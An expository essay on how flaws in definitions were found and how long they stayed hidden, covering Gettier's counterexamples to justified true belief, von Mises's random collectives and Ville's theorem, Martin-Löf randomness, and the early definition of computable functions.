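In *The Problem of Knowledge* (1956), the philosopher A. J. Ayer gave three conditions for a person to know a proposition. Roderick Chisholm gave three similar ones in *Perceiving* (1957).

| Condition | Ayer | Chisholm |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | P is true | P is true |
| Belief | S is sure that P is true | S accepts P |
| Justification | S has the right to be sure that P is true | S has adequate evidence for P |

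Philosophers usually treat both as versions of one definition, that knowledge is justified true belief. In *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?*, Gettier (1963) argued in three pages that these conditions are not sufficient for knowledge. He assumed that a person can be justified in believing something false, and that if S is justified in believing P, deduces Q from P and accepts Q as a result, then S is justified in believing Q.

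In Gettier's first case, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The company's president has assured Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has just counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith therefore has strong evidence that Jones will get the job and has ten coins in his pocket. From this he deduces that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. Since his premise is justified, so is his conclusion. But in fact Smith will get the job, and he also has ten coins in his pocket without knowing it.

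So Smith's conclusion is true, he believes it, and he has justification for it. By the definition, he knows that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. But he plainly doesn't know this, because he is relying on the coins in Jones's pocket, and the conclusion is true because of the coins in his own. Gettier noted that the same case, suitably adjusted, defeats Ayer's and Chisholm's versions.

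According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gettier Problems*, almost all epistemologists (philosophers who study knowledge) agree that in such cases the person doesn't know. Most people who read the story agree at once, although they had never thought of it themselves. This is partly because Gettier supplies every relevant fact, including the ones Smith lacks, so readers only have to decide whether the familiar word "know" applies. According to Turkewitz, the philosopher Timothy Williamson thinks that people judge the story with abilities such as finding the best explanation and working out what would happen in other circumstances. Readers also fill in what the story leaves out. For example, a colleague might also have told Smith that he would get the job, and Smith might have counted his own coins. Readers don't normally think of that version, but they don't need to rule it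 out, because the definition fails if a single ordinary version of the story is possible.

Producing a Gettier case is harder than judging one. It requires combining a well-supported false belief, a weaker conclusion that follows from it, and an unrelated fact that makes the conclusion true. People rarely notice this combination in everyday life, because someone in Smith's position has a true belief and sees nothing wrong.

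### Cases that came before Gettier's

Several people described similar cases before Gettier but did not use them as he did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001) quotes one from the Indian philosopher Dharmottara, who wrote in about 770. Thirsty travellers mistake a mirage for water, but when they reach the spot, they find water under a rock. In another case that writers often credit to him, a fire is not yet giving off smoke, but the smell of roasting meat has attracted a cloud of insects. A distant observer mistakes the insects for smoke and correctly concludes that there is a fire. In the fourteenth century Peter of Mantua described someone who sees Plato running, mistakes him for Socrates, and so believes that Socrates is running. Socrates is in fact running, but in Rome.

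Before Edmund Gettier's 1963 paper, Bertrand Russell came closest to giving a counterexample to the definition of knowledge as justified true belief. In *Human Knowledge* (1948), he described a man who looks at a stopped clock when it happens to show the right time. The man's belief about the time is true, but he doesn't know the time. A stopped twelve-hour clock is right for two minutes a day, so about one glance in 720 would give a true belief, and the man would notice nothing unusual about that glance.

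Nothing in Russell's story suggests that the man was wrong to trust the clock, so the story is a counterexample to justified true belief as well as to true belief. But Russell used it only to show that true belief is not enough. Dutant (2015), in *The Legend of the Justified True Belief Analysis*, points out that Russell then stated what looks like the definition his example refutes. It seems that recognising a case as "not knowledge" is easy, but realising which definitions the case refutes is a further step that Russell did not take.

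### How long the defect was hidden

If philosophers accepted the definition from Plato's time until 1963, they missed its defect for more than 2,300 years. Textbooks have made nearly as broad a claim about the definition's acceptance. Turri's *In Gettier's wake* quotes a 2001 textbook by Laurence BonJour, who thought it reasonable to say that virtually all philosophers seriously concerned with knowledge took some version of the definition for granted from Descartes until the middle of the twentieth century.

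Dutant argues that this history is a legend. On his account, most Western philosophers before the 1950s held that a belief is knowledge only if it has a "discernible mark of truth". A mark of truth is a property that only true beliefs can have. It is discernible if a sufficiently attentive person can always tell whether a belief has it. Descartes's "clear and distinct" ideas are the standard example. Smith's belief has no such mark, since a president's assurance can also support a false belief. Gettier's case is therefore no objection to this older view.

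The older view had the opposite fault, because few everyday beliefs carry a guarantee of truth. Sceptics had used this since antiquity to argue that people know almost nothing, and Locke accepted that knowledge was severely limited and that most other beliefs were only probable. Ayer and Chisholm dropped the demand for a guarantee partly to avoid these conclusions, but this change exposed their definitions to Gettier's counterexamples.

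Dutant also traces how justified true belief came to be called the traditional definition of knowledge. Chisholm presented it as his own suggestion in 1957, then called it "common" in 1966 and "traditional" in 1977. As late as 1960, Gilbert Ryle's encyclopedia entry on the theory of knowledge described the traditional view as being that knowledge is an infallible state of mind. But in 1967 another encyclopedia described justified true belief as the traditional definition, which Gettier had refuted.

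Verhaegh (2025), in *Justified True Belief*, reaches a compatible conclusion from different evidence. He found few attempts to define knowledge in nine English-language textbooks on the theory of knowledge from 1899 to 1959. Until the 1950s, scholars mostly read Plato as strictly separating knowledge from belief. Some then began to argue that he had accepted a definition of knowledge as true belief with an account. Verhaegh finds a definition close to justified true belief in a 1947 lecture by Ayer, and by 1952 Ryle was complaining of "quite a vogue" for such definitions.

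The lag was sixteen years counting from that lecture, seven from Ayer's book, and six from Chisholm's, which is not much longer than the four years for k-anonymity. Dutant calls his history a crude picture and allows for awkward cases, such as the medieval philosopher Nicholas of Autrecourt, who seems to have extended knowledge to what is only probable. His claim is also limited to Western philosophy. But even if some earlier philosophers held something like the definition, they did not spend two millennia testing it with invented cases, so it's misleading to treat the whole period as one long review.

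The lag after 1947 is more telling because the definition then had many expert readers. Verhaegh counted 174 articles in English-language philosophy journals between 1945 and 1962 with "know", "knowing" or "knowledge" in the title, though not all were about the theory of knowledge. Philosophers also had the method that later exposed the defect. Norman Malcolm, a philosopher at Cornell, had defended the use of hypothetical situations in 1942, and in 1952 he tested the concept of knowledge with a series about a walk in a gorge. In one, a walker says that he saw a lot of water flowing in the gorge that morning, so it won't be dry. If the party finds water, Malcolm wrote, there would be "no hesitation at all in saying that you knew".

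Malcolm's example becomes a counterexample to the definition if we add that the stream dried up at noon and a burst pipe refilled the gorge an hour later. The walker's belief is still true and he has the same good reason for it, but he doesn't know that there is water in the gorge. Malcolm had varied whether the walker had a reason and whether the belief was true, but not whether the reason was connected to why the belief was true. Gettier had been a graduate student at Cornell and credited Malcolm with the "dominant influence" on his development as a philosopher.

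### Repairs

An obvious repair was to add a fourth condition, that the belief does not rest on a false premise. This handles Smith, who reasoned from the falsehood that Jones would get the job. The proposal was popular at first, but as 1000-Word Philosophy's *The Gettier Problem and the Definition of Knowledge* (2014) recounts, Chisholm, Alvin Goldman and Carl Ginet soon challenged it. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of James, who sees what looks like a dog in a field. It is a robot that nobody could tell from a real dog by sight, but a real dog is hidden a few feet away, so his belief that there is a dog in the field is true. James simply looked, so he did not reason from a false premise, but he doesn't know there is a dog there.

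In its simplest form, the theory Goldman proposed in 1967 is that S knows P if and only if S has a true belief that P and the fact that P caused it. The hidden dog didn't cause James's belief, and the coins in Smith's pocket didn't cause Smith's, so neither of them knows. But in 1976 Goldman published a case by Ginet about a man called Henry, who is driving through a district full of fake barns that look exactly like real ones from the road. Henry happens to look at the only real barn and believes that it is a barn. The barn caused his belief, so the simple causal theory counts it as knowledge, but most philosophers think that he doesn't know, because he could so easily have been looking at a fake. Their verdict is less secure than the one about Smith, and the epistemologist Ernest Sosa accepts that Henry knows he is looking at a barn.

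Another approach, especially popular in the 1960s and 1970s, was to require that no further evidence would undermine the belief if the person learned of it. Smith fails this test, since he would drop his conclusion if he learned that Jones was not getting the job. But the condition can also rule out real knowledge. Keith Lehrer and Thomas Paxson, in *Knowledge: Undefeated Justified True Belief* (1969), described a man who sees Tom Grabit steal a library book. Tom's mother has said that Tom was miles away and that his twin brother was in the library. If the witness heard about her statement but nothing more, he would have reason to doubt what he saw. But she is a compulsive liar and there is no twin, so he knows that Tom took the book. Lehrer and Paxson therefore had to distinguish evidence that really undermines a belief from evidence that is merely misleading.

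### A recipe for counterexamples

Zagzebski (1994), in *The Inescapability of Gettier Problems*, argued that no repair of this general kind could work. Take any definition on which S knows P if P is true, S believes P, and the belief meets some further condition X. X might be justification, justification plus a fourth condition, or something else. A counterexample can then be constructed in two steps:

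1. Describe a case in which the belief meets X but is false through bad luck. There must be such a case unless X guarantees truth, and if it did, the definition would not need to mention truth separately.
2. Keep everything that bears on X the same, and change some unrelated fact so that the belief becomes true after all.

The belief now satisfies the definition, but it is true only because good luck has cancelled out bad luck. Zagzebski applied the method to Alvin Plantinga's proposal, which required that the person's faculties be working properly in a suitable environment. Mary has good eyesight and often recognises her husband in his usual chair from fifteen feet away in dim light. One evening the man in the chair is his brother, who looks very like him. She has good reason to think the brother is in Australia. Her faculties are working as well as usual, but she falsely believes that her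 husband is in the living room. Zagzebski then puts the husband in the same room, out of Mary's sight, which makes the belief true without making it knowledge.

Zagzebski also considered the requirement that no further evidence would undermine the belief. The strong form guarantees truth, because some fact would always count against a false belief. The recipe produces counterexamples to weaker forms. Dr Jones concludes from symptoms and a blood test that her patient has virus X. All her evidence is true, and nothing available to her counts significantly against the diagnosis. But an unknown virus is causing the symptoms, and the patient's antibodies remain from an old infection. He has also caught virus X, but too recently for it to have affected his symptoms or antibodies. Her diagnosis is therefore true, but she doesn't know that he has the virus.

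The recipe doesn't work on the causal theory, which requires the believed fact to cause the belief and so already guarantees truth. Challenging that theory took a separate counterexample, the barn case. Zagzebski described three ways to avoid the recipe. Philosophers could require justification to guarantee truth, an option that resembles the older view Dutant describes and that few of them supported. They could make justification and truth almost independent and accept lucky true beliefs as knowledge. Or they could add a condition that excludes luck, but then they would have to explain which kinds of luck matter, since someone who wins an encyclopedia in a raffle and learns from it is lucky but does gain knowledge.

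Gettier published his counterexamples to the definition of knowledge as justified true belief in 1963, and Zagzebski published a recipe for constructing more in 1994. With it, someone who has no idea how to define knowledge can refute a whole family of definitions in a few minutes. This supports the view that evaluating a definition is easier than producing one, but only when the definition is rejected. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no definition of knowledge has gained wide acceptance.

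### Whether a counterexample must defeat a definition

In *What Good Are Counterexamples?* (2003), Brian Weatherson questioned whether philosophers should have rejected the definition. He argued that judgements about cases are evidence, but that people make systematic mistakes in them. A simple, systematic theory that gets most cases right may therefore be more trustworthy than a judgement that conflicts with it, particularly if accepting the judgement would mean adopting a complicated, piecemeal theory. Justified true belief is simple and fits nearly all everyday uses of "know", while the proposed repairs became steadily more complicated. Weatherson tentatively suggested that philosophers should perhaps have asked why Gettier's cases mislead people, rather than what the definition was missing. If he is right, they rejected a correct definition.

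Overruling ordinary judgements in this way has respectable precedents. Carnap's example of explication was the word "fish", which people once applied to whales. Zoologists replaced it with a narrower concept because it supported more general laws, and nobody now treats whales as counterexamples to the new concept.

But judgements about Gettier's cases seem harder to change than typical errors. A gambler who thinks that black is due after a run of red will often give up the idea once someone explains the odds, whereas sixty years of discussion have not persuaded most epistemologists that Smith knows. Agreement is not quite complete. Turri argues in *Is Knowledge Justified True Belief?* that at least one way of resisting the cases partly succeeds, though he still thinks they reveal a flaw in the definition.

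If Weatherson is right, evaluating a definition depends more on producing alternatives. On his view, a counterexample has to be weighed against the definition's simplicity and its success in other cases, so the evaluator also needs to know what the alternatives are, and someone has to produce them. If one good counterexample were enough, an evaluator could reject a definition without having a better one. Justified true belief looked worse in 1964, when philosophers could still expect a neat repair, than it does after decades without one.

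It may also be possible to support Gettier's verdict without relying on intuition alone. Edward Craig's 1990 book, as the Stanford Encyclopedia describes it, starts from the purpose of the concept of knowledge, which Craig took to be helping people pick out reliable informants. By that standard Smith does badly, since he would tell anyone who asked that Jones was going to get the job. But Craig's own account of knowledge also has intuitive counterexamples, so judging a definition by its purpose doesn't remove the conflict with intuition.

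## Random sequences, from von Mises to Martin-Löf

Philosophers tested definitions of knowledge one invented story at a time. In mathematics, a single theorem can show how a definition behaves in infinitely many cases, but thinking of the theorem can take a long time, as it did in the attempt to define a random sequence.

The aim is to define a random sequence, meaning an endless sequence of results that looks as if it came from tossing a fair coin. With 1 for heads and 0 for tails, the alternating sequence 010101… doesn't look random. But probability alone doesn't explain why, since any particular run of twenty tosses has the same chance, 1 in 1,048,576, whether or not it alternates. *On the history of martingales in the study of randomness* (Bienvenu, Shafer and Shen, 2009) recounts how mathematicians debated this puzzle in the eighteenth century. They asked whether anyone who saw letters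 on a table spelling ROMA could rule out chance, when every other arrangement was just as likely.

### Von Mises's collectives

In 1919 the applied mathematician and philosopher Richard von Mises proposed that probability theory should be about random sequences, as geometry is about lines and planes. He called these sequences collectives. For coin tosses, a collective has to meet two conditions:

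- **Limit:** the proportion of heads in the first n tosses approaches a fixed number p as n grows.
- **Selection:** the proportion of heads approaches the same p in every infinite subsequence that an admissible selection rule picks out.

A selection rule determines which tosses to include. It is admissible if the choice to include a toss doesn't depend on that toss's result, though it may depend on earlier results. "Take every toss whose number is prime" is admissible, and so is "take every toss that follows nine heads in a row".

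The sequence 010101… meets the limit condition with p equal to one half. But the rule "take every second toss" picks out 1111…, in which the proportion of heads is 1, so the sequence is not a collective. A gambler who bet on heads at every second toss would never lose. Von Mises saw the selection condition as a principle that no gambling system can work, and compared it to the conservation of energy, which rules out perpetual motion machines. He thought both principles rested on experience.

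The limit condition was also open to doubt. In 1909 Émile Borel proved that the proportion of heads from a fair coin approaches one half with probability one. According to *Roots of Randomness*, a chapter on von Mises by the logician Michiel van Lambalgen, the mathematician Hugo Steinhaus still called this result Borel's paradox in 1923, because such regularity seemed incompatible with chance. So the people judging von Mises's definition did not all start with the same idea of randomness.

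### Whether collectives exist

The most common early objection was that there are no collectives. Suppose a sequence has heads at tosses 2, 3, 7, 10 and so on. The selection rule "take tosses 2, 3, 7, 10, …" then picks only heads. Since every sequence with infinitely many heads has a rule like this, no sequence with p strictly between 0 and 1 can meet the selection condition. The set theorist Erich Kamke made this argument in a report to the German mathematical society.

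Von Mises answered that the rule isn't admissible, because nobody could write the list without knowing the results. This is a sensible reply, but it makes the admissibility of a list of numbers depend on how someone obtained it, and von Mises's definition did not state that dependence in mathematical terms. The mathematician Erhard Tornier thought that choosing tosses without regard to their results made good practical sense but could never have a purely mathematical definition.

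Arthur Copeland in 1928, Hans Reichenbach in 1932 and Karl Popper in 1935 each suggested solving the problem by allowing only rules that pick a toss when the tosses just before it match a fixed pattern, such as "take the toss after heads, heads, tails". Sequences that pass this test are easy to construct. One method, due to D. G. Champernowne, is to write out all the finite strings of 0s and 1s in order: 0, 1, 00, 01, 10, 11, 000 and so on. Von Mises rejected the suggestion because anyone who knows the recipe for such a sequence can predict every toss. He could see that the narrower definition was wrong even though he had no exact definition of his own.

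Popper presented his ideas in February 1935 at a mathematical seminar in Vienna. Abraham Wald, a member of the seminar, immediately responded with a proposal that did satisfy von Mises. He fixed a countable set of rules, meaning a set whose members can be listed as first, second, third and so on. Any formal language has only countably many formulas, so the rules people can write in it form such a set.

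Wald showed that collectives always exist for a countable set of rules. For example, when a rule selects tosses of a fair coin, the probability that it selects an infinite subsequence with the wrong proportion of heads is zero. The probability that any of countably many rules does so is also zero, so almost every sequence passes all the rules. Kamke's objection fails because the countable set need not include the rule that selects only a given sequence's heads. Wald announced his result in January 1936 and published the proofs in 1937.

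In 1940 the logician Alonzo Church chose the computable rules, a countable set made up of the rules that a computer program could carry out. In *Roots of Randomness*, van Lambalgen objects that this set is too small. Von Mises's theory calculates the chance that two coins both land heads by picking tosses of one coin according to the results of the other. This is a fair way of choosing tosses, but no program can predict the second coin's results, so the computable rules exclude it.

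### Ville's theorem

Jean Ville, a French doctoral student, was in the Vienna seminar when Popper and Wald spoke. Many French probabilists held that probability theory connects to the world only through predictions that have a probability of one, or close to it. One such prediction is that the proportion of heads in fair coin tosses approaches one half, and Ville asked whether collectives satisfied the others too. He found that for any countable set of selection rules, there is a sequence that meets both of von Mises's conditions, with p equal to one half, but whose running proportion of heads never falls below one half.

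A method that Wald used to construct collectives shows how this can happen. Take just two rules, "take every toss" and "take every second toss". Even-numbered tosses fall under both rules and odd-numbered tosses under only one, so there are two groups of tosses. Make each group alternate, starting with heads:

| Toss | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group | odd | even | odd | even | odd | even | odd | even |
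| Result | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Heads so far | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Tails so far | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Both rules pick subsequences in which the proportion of heads approaches one half. But neither group ever has more tails than heads, so the whole sequence never does. The sequence 11001100… obviously isn't random, and the rule "take every fourth toss" would show this by picking only tails. Adding that rule to the set doesn't help, because it creates new groups, and the same method then produces a new sequence that never has more tails than heads.

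With an infinite set of rules, simply adding the rules one at a time can fail, as Lieb, Osherson and Weinstein (2018) point out in *Elementary Proof of a Theorem of Jean Ville*. After each new rule is added, an older rule might pick just one toss, always one that the new rule also picks, so that the toss falls in a new group. Each new group starts with the same result, so the older rule would pick that result almost every time. They avoid the problem by ignoring the newer rules at a given toss until the groups formed by the older rules have come up often enough to balance.

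The probability that tails never leads in the first 2n tosses of a fair coin is the number of ways to choose n things from 2n, divided by 4ⁿ, which is roughly 1/√(πn). That is 8% for 100 tosses, 0.8% for 10,000 and 0.08% for a million. It shrinks towards zero as the tosses continue, so tails will eventually lead with probability 1.

Ville's sequence also breaks a more precise law about how far the number of heads strays from n/2. According to the law of the iterated logarithm, the number of heads from a fair coin will, with probability one, rise above n/2 by 99% of the following amount infinitely often, and fall below n/2 by as much infinitely often:

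√(n ln ln n / 2)

After a million tosses this amount is about 1,146. In Ville's sequence, the number of heads never falls below n/2 at all.

Heads are never behind in this sequence, so the rule "take the next toss whenever heads are behind" picks no tosses. It therefore can't rule the sequence out, because the selection condition applies only to rules that pick infinitely many tosses. The definition can't require every computable rule to pick infinitely many, because no sequence could meet that requirement for both "take every toss if the first was heads" and "take every toss if the first was tails".

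### Betting strategies

Ville proposed using betting strategies, which he called martingales, in place of selection rules. A gambler starts with one unit of money and bets on each toss at even odds, staking as much as she likes of what she has. If m(x) is her capital after the results x, fair odds mean that

m(x) = (m(x1) + m(x0)) / 2

where x1 is x followed by heads and x0 is x followed by tails. A sequence fails Ville's test if her capital grows without limit. Ville showed that for any property that a fair coin's results have with probability zero, there is a single strategy that wins without limit on every sequence with that property.

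A simple strategy works against Ville's own counterexample. The gambler starts with one unit and bets one unit on heads at every toss until she has nothing left, so her capital is always one more than the lead of heads over tails. If the coin is fair, she eventually goes bankrupt with probability one. On Ville's sequence she never does, because heads never fall behind tails.

Whether she becomes rich depends on the rules in the set. Suppose that for every number k they include "take the next toss whenever heads lead by exactly k", as Church's set does. If the lead did not grow without limit, there would be a smallest lead that recurred infinitely often. From some point on, the toss after each recurrence would have to be heads, since tails would make the lead smaller. The rule for that lead would pick a subsequence in which the proportion of heads approaches 1, which violates the selection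 condition. So the lead must grow without limit, and the gambler's capital grows with it. The proportion of heads can still approach one half because the lead may grow very slowly. For example, a lead of 50 after a million tosses means that 50.0025% were heads.

### The Geneva debate

In October 1937 most of the world's leading probabilists met in Geneva, where William Feller, Paul Lévy and Maurice Fréchet all criticised collectives. Ville could not publish his proofs until his university accepted his thesis, so his supervisor, Fréchet, presented the results for him. Wald complained that people who had criticised the theory for excluding some sequences were now criticising it for not excluding enough. Von Mises was absent but replied in French in the proceedings: "I accept this theorem, but I do not see an objection in it."

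Von Mises's position is easier to defend than it may sound. He wanted a theory of real series of tosses, which are always finite, and used infinite sequences only as a simplification. Heads stay level or ahead throughout 100 tosses about once in every twelve or thirteen attempts, so a real series that began like Ville's sequence would not be unusual. A version of the law of the iterated logarithm for finite series does follow from his conditions.

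A sequence also can't obey every law that holds with probability one. For any infinite sequence, a fair coin has probability one of not producing it, so the sequence itself breaks at least that law. Anyone defining randomness therefore has to choose which laws to require. In *Roots of Randomness*, van Lambalgen argues that Fréchet, unlike von Mises, assumed that probability is a physical property of the coin from which facts about frequencies follow. Von Mises defined probability as a frequency in a collective, so he had no reason to require collectives to obey a law merely because it had probability one.

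Ville's argument about gambling is harder to answer because it uses von Mises's own standard. Von Mises had justified the selection condition by claiming that gambling systems are impossible, and he seems to have assumed that any system for winning without limit must work by finding tosses with a different proportion of heads. Ville showed that this assumption was false. Van Lambalgen accepts the objection but considers it "of no consequence". That seems too lenient, since the selection condition was supposed to rule out any system for winning without limit.

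Some of the disagreement, as with k-anonymity, was about which notion was being defined. *Randomness* distinguishes the absence of any regularity from "stochastic randomness", the subject of probability theory. Ville's sequence is a clear counterexample if the definition is meant to capture the absence of any regularity, but von Mises could reasonably keep his definition if it only has to supply what a frequency theory of probability needs for its calculations.

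Wald proposed a fix. He called a selection rule singular if it has probability zero of picking infinitely many tosses of a fair coin. One such rule is "Take the next toss if heads have never been behind." His stronger definition requires that no singular rule in the chosen set pick infinitely many tosses from a collective, so adding this rule to the set excludes Ville's sequence. Fréchet admired the idea but objected that it made von Mises's theory less simple. As far as Bienvenu and colleagues know, nobody took it further at the time.

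Ville's own alternative fared no better. Feller, reviewing Ville's 1936 announcement, summarised the claim in two sentences and made clear that he could not see why Ville wanted to prove it. Von Mises admitted that he did not understand the theory, and the probabilist Bruno de Finetti misstated the new definition in his summary of the conference. Decades later Lévy wrote to Fréchet that he had never quite understood what a martingale was, and that two other prominent probabilists had told him the same. Ville's definition was better, but some of the people best qualified to judge it did not recognise this. Part of the reason is probably that Fréchet's explanation at Geneva was very compressed and the notation in Ville's book was heavy.

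### How long the fault stayed hidden

Ville stated his result without proof in July 1936, seventeen years after von Mises published the definition. The example of the one-sided sequence appeared in Fréchet's conference paper in 1938, and Ville's book with the proofs followed in 1939. The definition had many critics in the meantime. In *Roots of Randomness*, van Lambalgen describes their debate as monotonous, with the same objections and answers recurring, and names Ville's construction as the one major exception.

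The lag is only six months if it is counted from Wald's announcement of an exact version of the definition, in January 1936, to Ville's announcement. Before Wald's version, von Mises could have answered any awkward sequence by saying that some further admissible rule would exclude it. Wald's 1937 paper even contained sequences with the fault, because the method in the table above produces them. A reader could have noticed the fault by counting, as Bienvenu and colleagues did much later. But one bad sequence would have shown only that one set of rules was too small. Closer study of the definition would not have been enough to show that every countable set was too small, which required a new theorem.

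Von Mises's definition kept its supporters after Ville's objection was published. Church's 1940 paper, which many regarded as the last word on collectives, does not mention Ville. *Algorithmic information theory and martingales* (2009) says that Church could have defined random sequences with computable martingales, but probably did not realise their importance. In September 1940 von Mises told a meeting of American statisticians that his theory was "free from contradictions and obscurities of any kind".

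### Martin-Löf's definition

By the 1950s almost all mathematicians used Andrei Kolmogorov's 1933 axioms for probability. These assign probabilities to sets of sequences but do not define randomness for individual sequences. Most mathematicians had no need to identify random sequences, so they dropped the notion rather than repairing its definition.

Kolmogorov returned to the problem in the 1960s. He defined the complexity of a finite string as the length of the shortest program that produces it, and in 1965 he suggested that the most complex strings are the random ones. A million alternating tosses have low complexity, because a short program can print them. Per Martin-Löf, a Swedish student working in Moscow, tried to extend the idea to infinite sequences. He first considered requiring that the first n tosses always have complexity n, give or take a fixed constant. Before publishing the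 proposal, he proved that no sequence satisfies it, because in every sequence the complexity of the first n tosses sometimes falls below n by more than any fixed constant.

Martin-Löf's 1966 definition uses probability instead. An opening is any finite string of results that could begin a sequence, and an opening of length n has probability 1/2ⁿ. He called a set of sequences effectively null if there is a program that takes any ε > 0 and lists openings with a total probability of at most ε, such that every sequence in the set starts with one of them. A sequence is random if it belongs to no effectively null set.

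One example is the set of sequences in which every second toss is heads. For ε = 1/1,000, the program can list every opening of 20 tosses in which all ten even-numbered tosses are heads. There are 1,024 of these, each with probability 1/1,048,576, so their total probability is 1/1,024. The sequences in which heads never fall behind also form an effectively null set. For ε = 1/100, it is enough to list the openings of 6,400 tosses in which heads are never behind. So Ville's sequence is not random by this definition.

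There are only countably many programs, so the effectively null sets together have probability zero, and almost every sequence is random. Martin-Löf also proved that a single effectively null set contains all the others. His definition doesn't require a choice of selection rules, which von Mises had left open, once the notion of a program is fixed. Martin-Löf later recalled that he had not known the work of Wald, Church or Ville when he began, and had taken from Borel the idea that a random sequence avoids properties with probability zero. According to *An operational characterization of the notion of probability by algorithmic randomness II* (2019), he regarded a version of his notion that allows for biased coins as exactly the collective that von Mises had wanted to define.

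### Agreement between definitions

In the 1970s mathematicians found that several other definitions picked out the same sequences as Martin-Löf's. Claus-Peter Schnorr showed that a sequence is random in Martin-Löf's sense exactly when no betting strategy in a certain class can win an unlimited amount on it. He and Leonid Levin, a student of Kolmogorov's, independently revived the idea that random sequences are incompressible. They changed the measure of complexity to remove the dips in complexity that had made Martin-Löf's first proposal fail. The sequences whose openings all have maximal complexity under the new measure turned out to be the ones Martin-Löf had defined as random.

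The agreement between definitions based on probability, betting and compression is reassuring, because a mistake in one would probably not appear in the others. But the definitions were not fully independent. Schnorr had learned the subject from notes on Martin-Löf's lectures, and he and Levin knew which sequences a successful measure of complexity had to classify as random.

Gregory Chaitin's definition is better evidence. In a 1975 paper he proposed his own measure of complexity and suggested calling a sequence random if the complexity of its first n tosses never falls more than a fixed amount below n. Schnorr, who was refereeing the paper, told him that this was equivalent to Martin-Löf's definition. Wald's neglected repair also agrees with it. Bienvenu and colleagues note that if the set consists of the computable singular rules, the sequences that survive are exactly Martin-Löf's. Yet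 Wald had proposed the repair almost thirty years before Martin-Löf's paper, while trying to defend a frequency theory of probability.

### Schnorr's objection

Schnorr was not satisfied with the definition he had helped to support. The betting strategies that match it are "lower semicomputable", meaning that a program can produce better and better estimates of the gambler's capital from below, but there may be no way to compute how close they are. Schnorr asked why approximations from below should be enough without approximations from above. He thought that a strategy should be computable, so that a program can calculate the capital to any required accuracy.

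The difference matters, because Schnorr proved that some sequences defeat every computable strategy but are not random in Martin-Löf's sense. In his view Martin-Löf's definition therefore excluded too much, whereas von Mises's had excluded too little. In his 1971 book he proposed a weaker definition, now known as Schnorr randomness. It counts a set as null only if the openings that the program lists have a total probability of exactly ε, rather than at most ε. There is also a definition of intermediate strength:

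| Definition | A sequence is random if | Sequences that qualify |
|---|---|---|
| Martin-Löf randomness | no lower semicomputable strategy wins on it without limit | fewest |
| Computable randomness | no computable strategy wins on it without limit | more |
| Schnorr randomness | no computable strategy keeps beating a computable target that grows without limit | most |

All three definitions exclude Ville's sequence, so it gives no reason to prefer one of them. Ordinary judgements about coin tosses help little with the sequences on which the definitions differ, because no program can print any of those sequences for someone to look at. Agreement with other definitions doesn't settle the matter either, since Schnorr's objection applies to every definition equivalent to Martin-Löf's.

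## Computable functions and Gödel's refusal

Church's repair of von Mises's definition and Martin-Löf's definition of randomness both rely on an exact notion of what a program can compute. Logicians agreed on that notion only in the later 1930s. Early in 1934 Church had proposed a definition that almost all logicians now regard as correct, but Kurt Gödel turned it down. Few people were better qualified to judge it than Gödel, who in 1931 had proved his incompleteness theorems about the limits of what anyone can prove within a formal system.

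### Calculating by rule

In the 1930s a "computer" was a person who did calculations for a living. Logicians wanted to define the functions whose values such a person could calculate by following fixed rules, given unlimited time and paper. Church called these functions effectively calculable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) lists the usual conditions for such a method. It has finitely many exact instructions, they lead to the result in finitely many steps, a person could carry them out with only pencil and paper, and doing so takes no insight or ingenuity. Long multiplication meets all four conditions.

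People can usually recognise a method of calculation, such as long multiplication, without an exact definition. Logicians needed one because of a problem that David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann called the main problem of mathematical logic in 1928. The problem was to find a method for deciding whether any given formula of first-order logic, the standard logic of "all" and "some", is provable. If someone had found a method, others could have recognised it without a definition. But proving that no method exists requires a claim about every possible method, and therefore a definition of what a method is.

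An earlier candidate had already failed. In 1923 Thoralf Skolem introduced the functions now called primitive recursive, which people build up from simple ones by using the value at n to define the value at n + 1. Addition is repeated adding of 1, multiplication is repeated addition, and raising to a power is repeated multiplication. For some time people thought that these were all the calculable functions, according to a passage that Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008), in *A Natural Axiomatization of Computability and Proof of Church's Thesis*, quote from the logician Henk Barendregt. Then in 1928 Ackermann published a counterexample. A simplified version applies the nth operation in the series to n and n:

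| n | Operation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 + 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 × 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3³ | 27 |
| 4 | 4 to the power of 4 to the power of 4 to the power of 4 | a number with about 8 × 10¹⁵³ digits |

Anyone could work out these values by rule, given enough paper. But the function grows faster than every primitive recursive function, so it is not one of them. The lag was five years, and anyone judging a new candidate in 1934 had reason to be careful.

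### Church's proposal

Church's candidate came from the lambda calculus, a system he invented in which calculating means substituting one formula into another. The number 2 is the formula for applying a function twice, 3 is the formula for applying it three times, and so on. A function is lambda-definable if some formula, applied to the formula for any number n, reduces by substitution to the formula for the function's value at n.

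Adding 1 is easy in this system, because it means applying the function once more. Subtracting 1 is much harder, because there is no obvious way to undo an application. Kleene (1981), in *Origins of Recursive Function Theory*, recalled that he thought of a way to do it in 1932, when he was Church's student. When he showed it to Church, who would later propose the definition, Church said that he had just about convinced himself that it was impossible. Kleene went on to find lambda definitions for one calculable function after another.

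When Church finally proposed that the lambda-definable functions were all the calculable ones, Kleene tried to refute him. He used a standard technique called diagonalization. Suppose there is a mechanical way to list some calculable functions as f₁, f₂, f₃ and so on. Then define

g(n) = fₙ(n) + 1

The function g is calculable, but it isn't on the list, because it differs from f₁ at 1, from f₂ at 2, and so on. The definitions of the primitive recursive functions can go on such a list, so some calculable functions are not primitive recursive. The argument fails for lambda formulas because some of them never reduce to a number. Someone calculating g could wait forever for a value of fₙ(n), and there is no mechanical way to remove the formulas that never reduce to a number from the list. Kleene saw this and "became overnight a supporter of the thesis".

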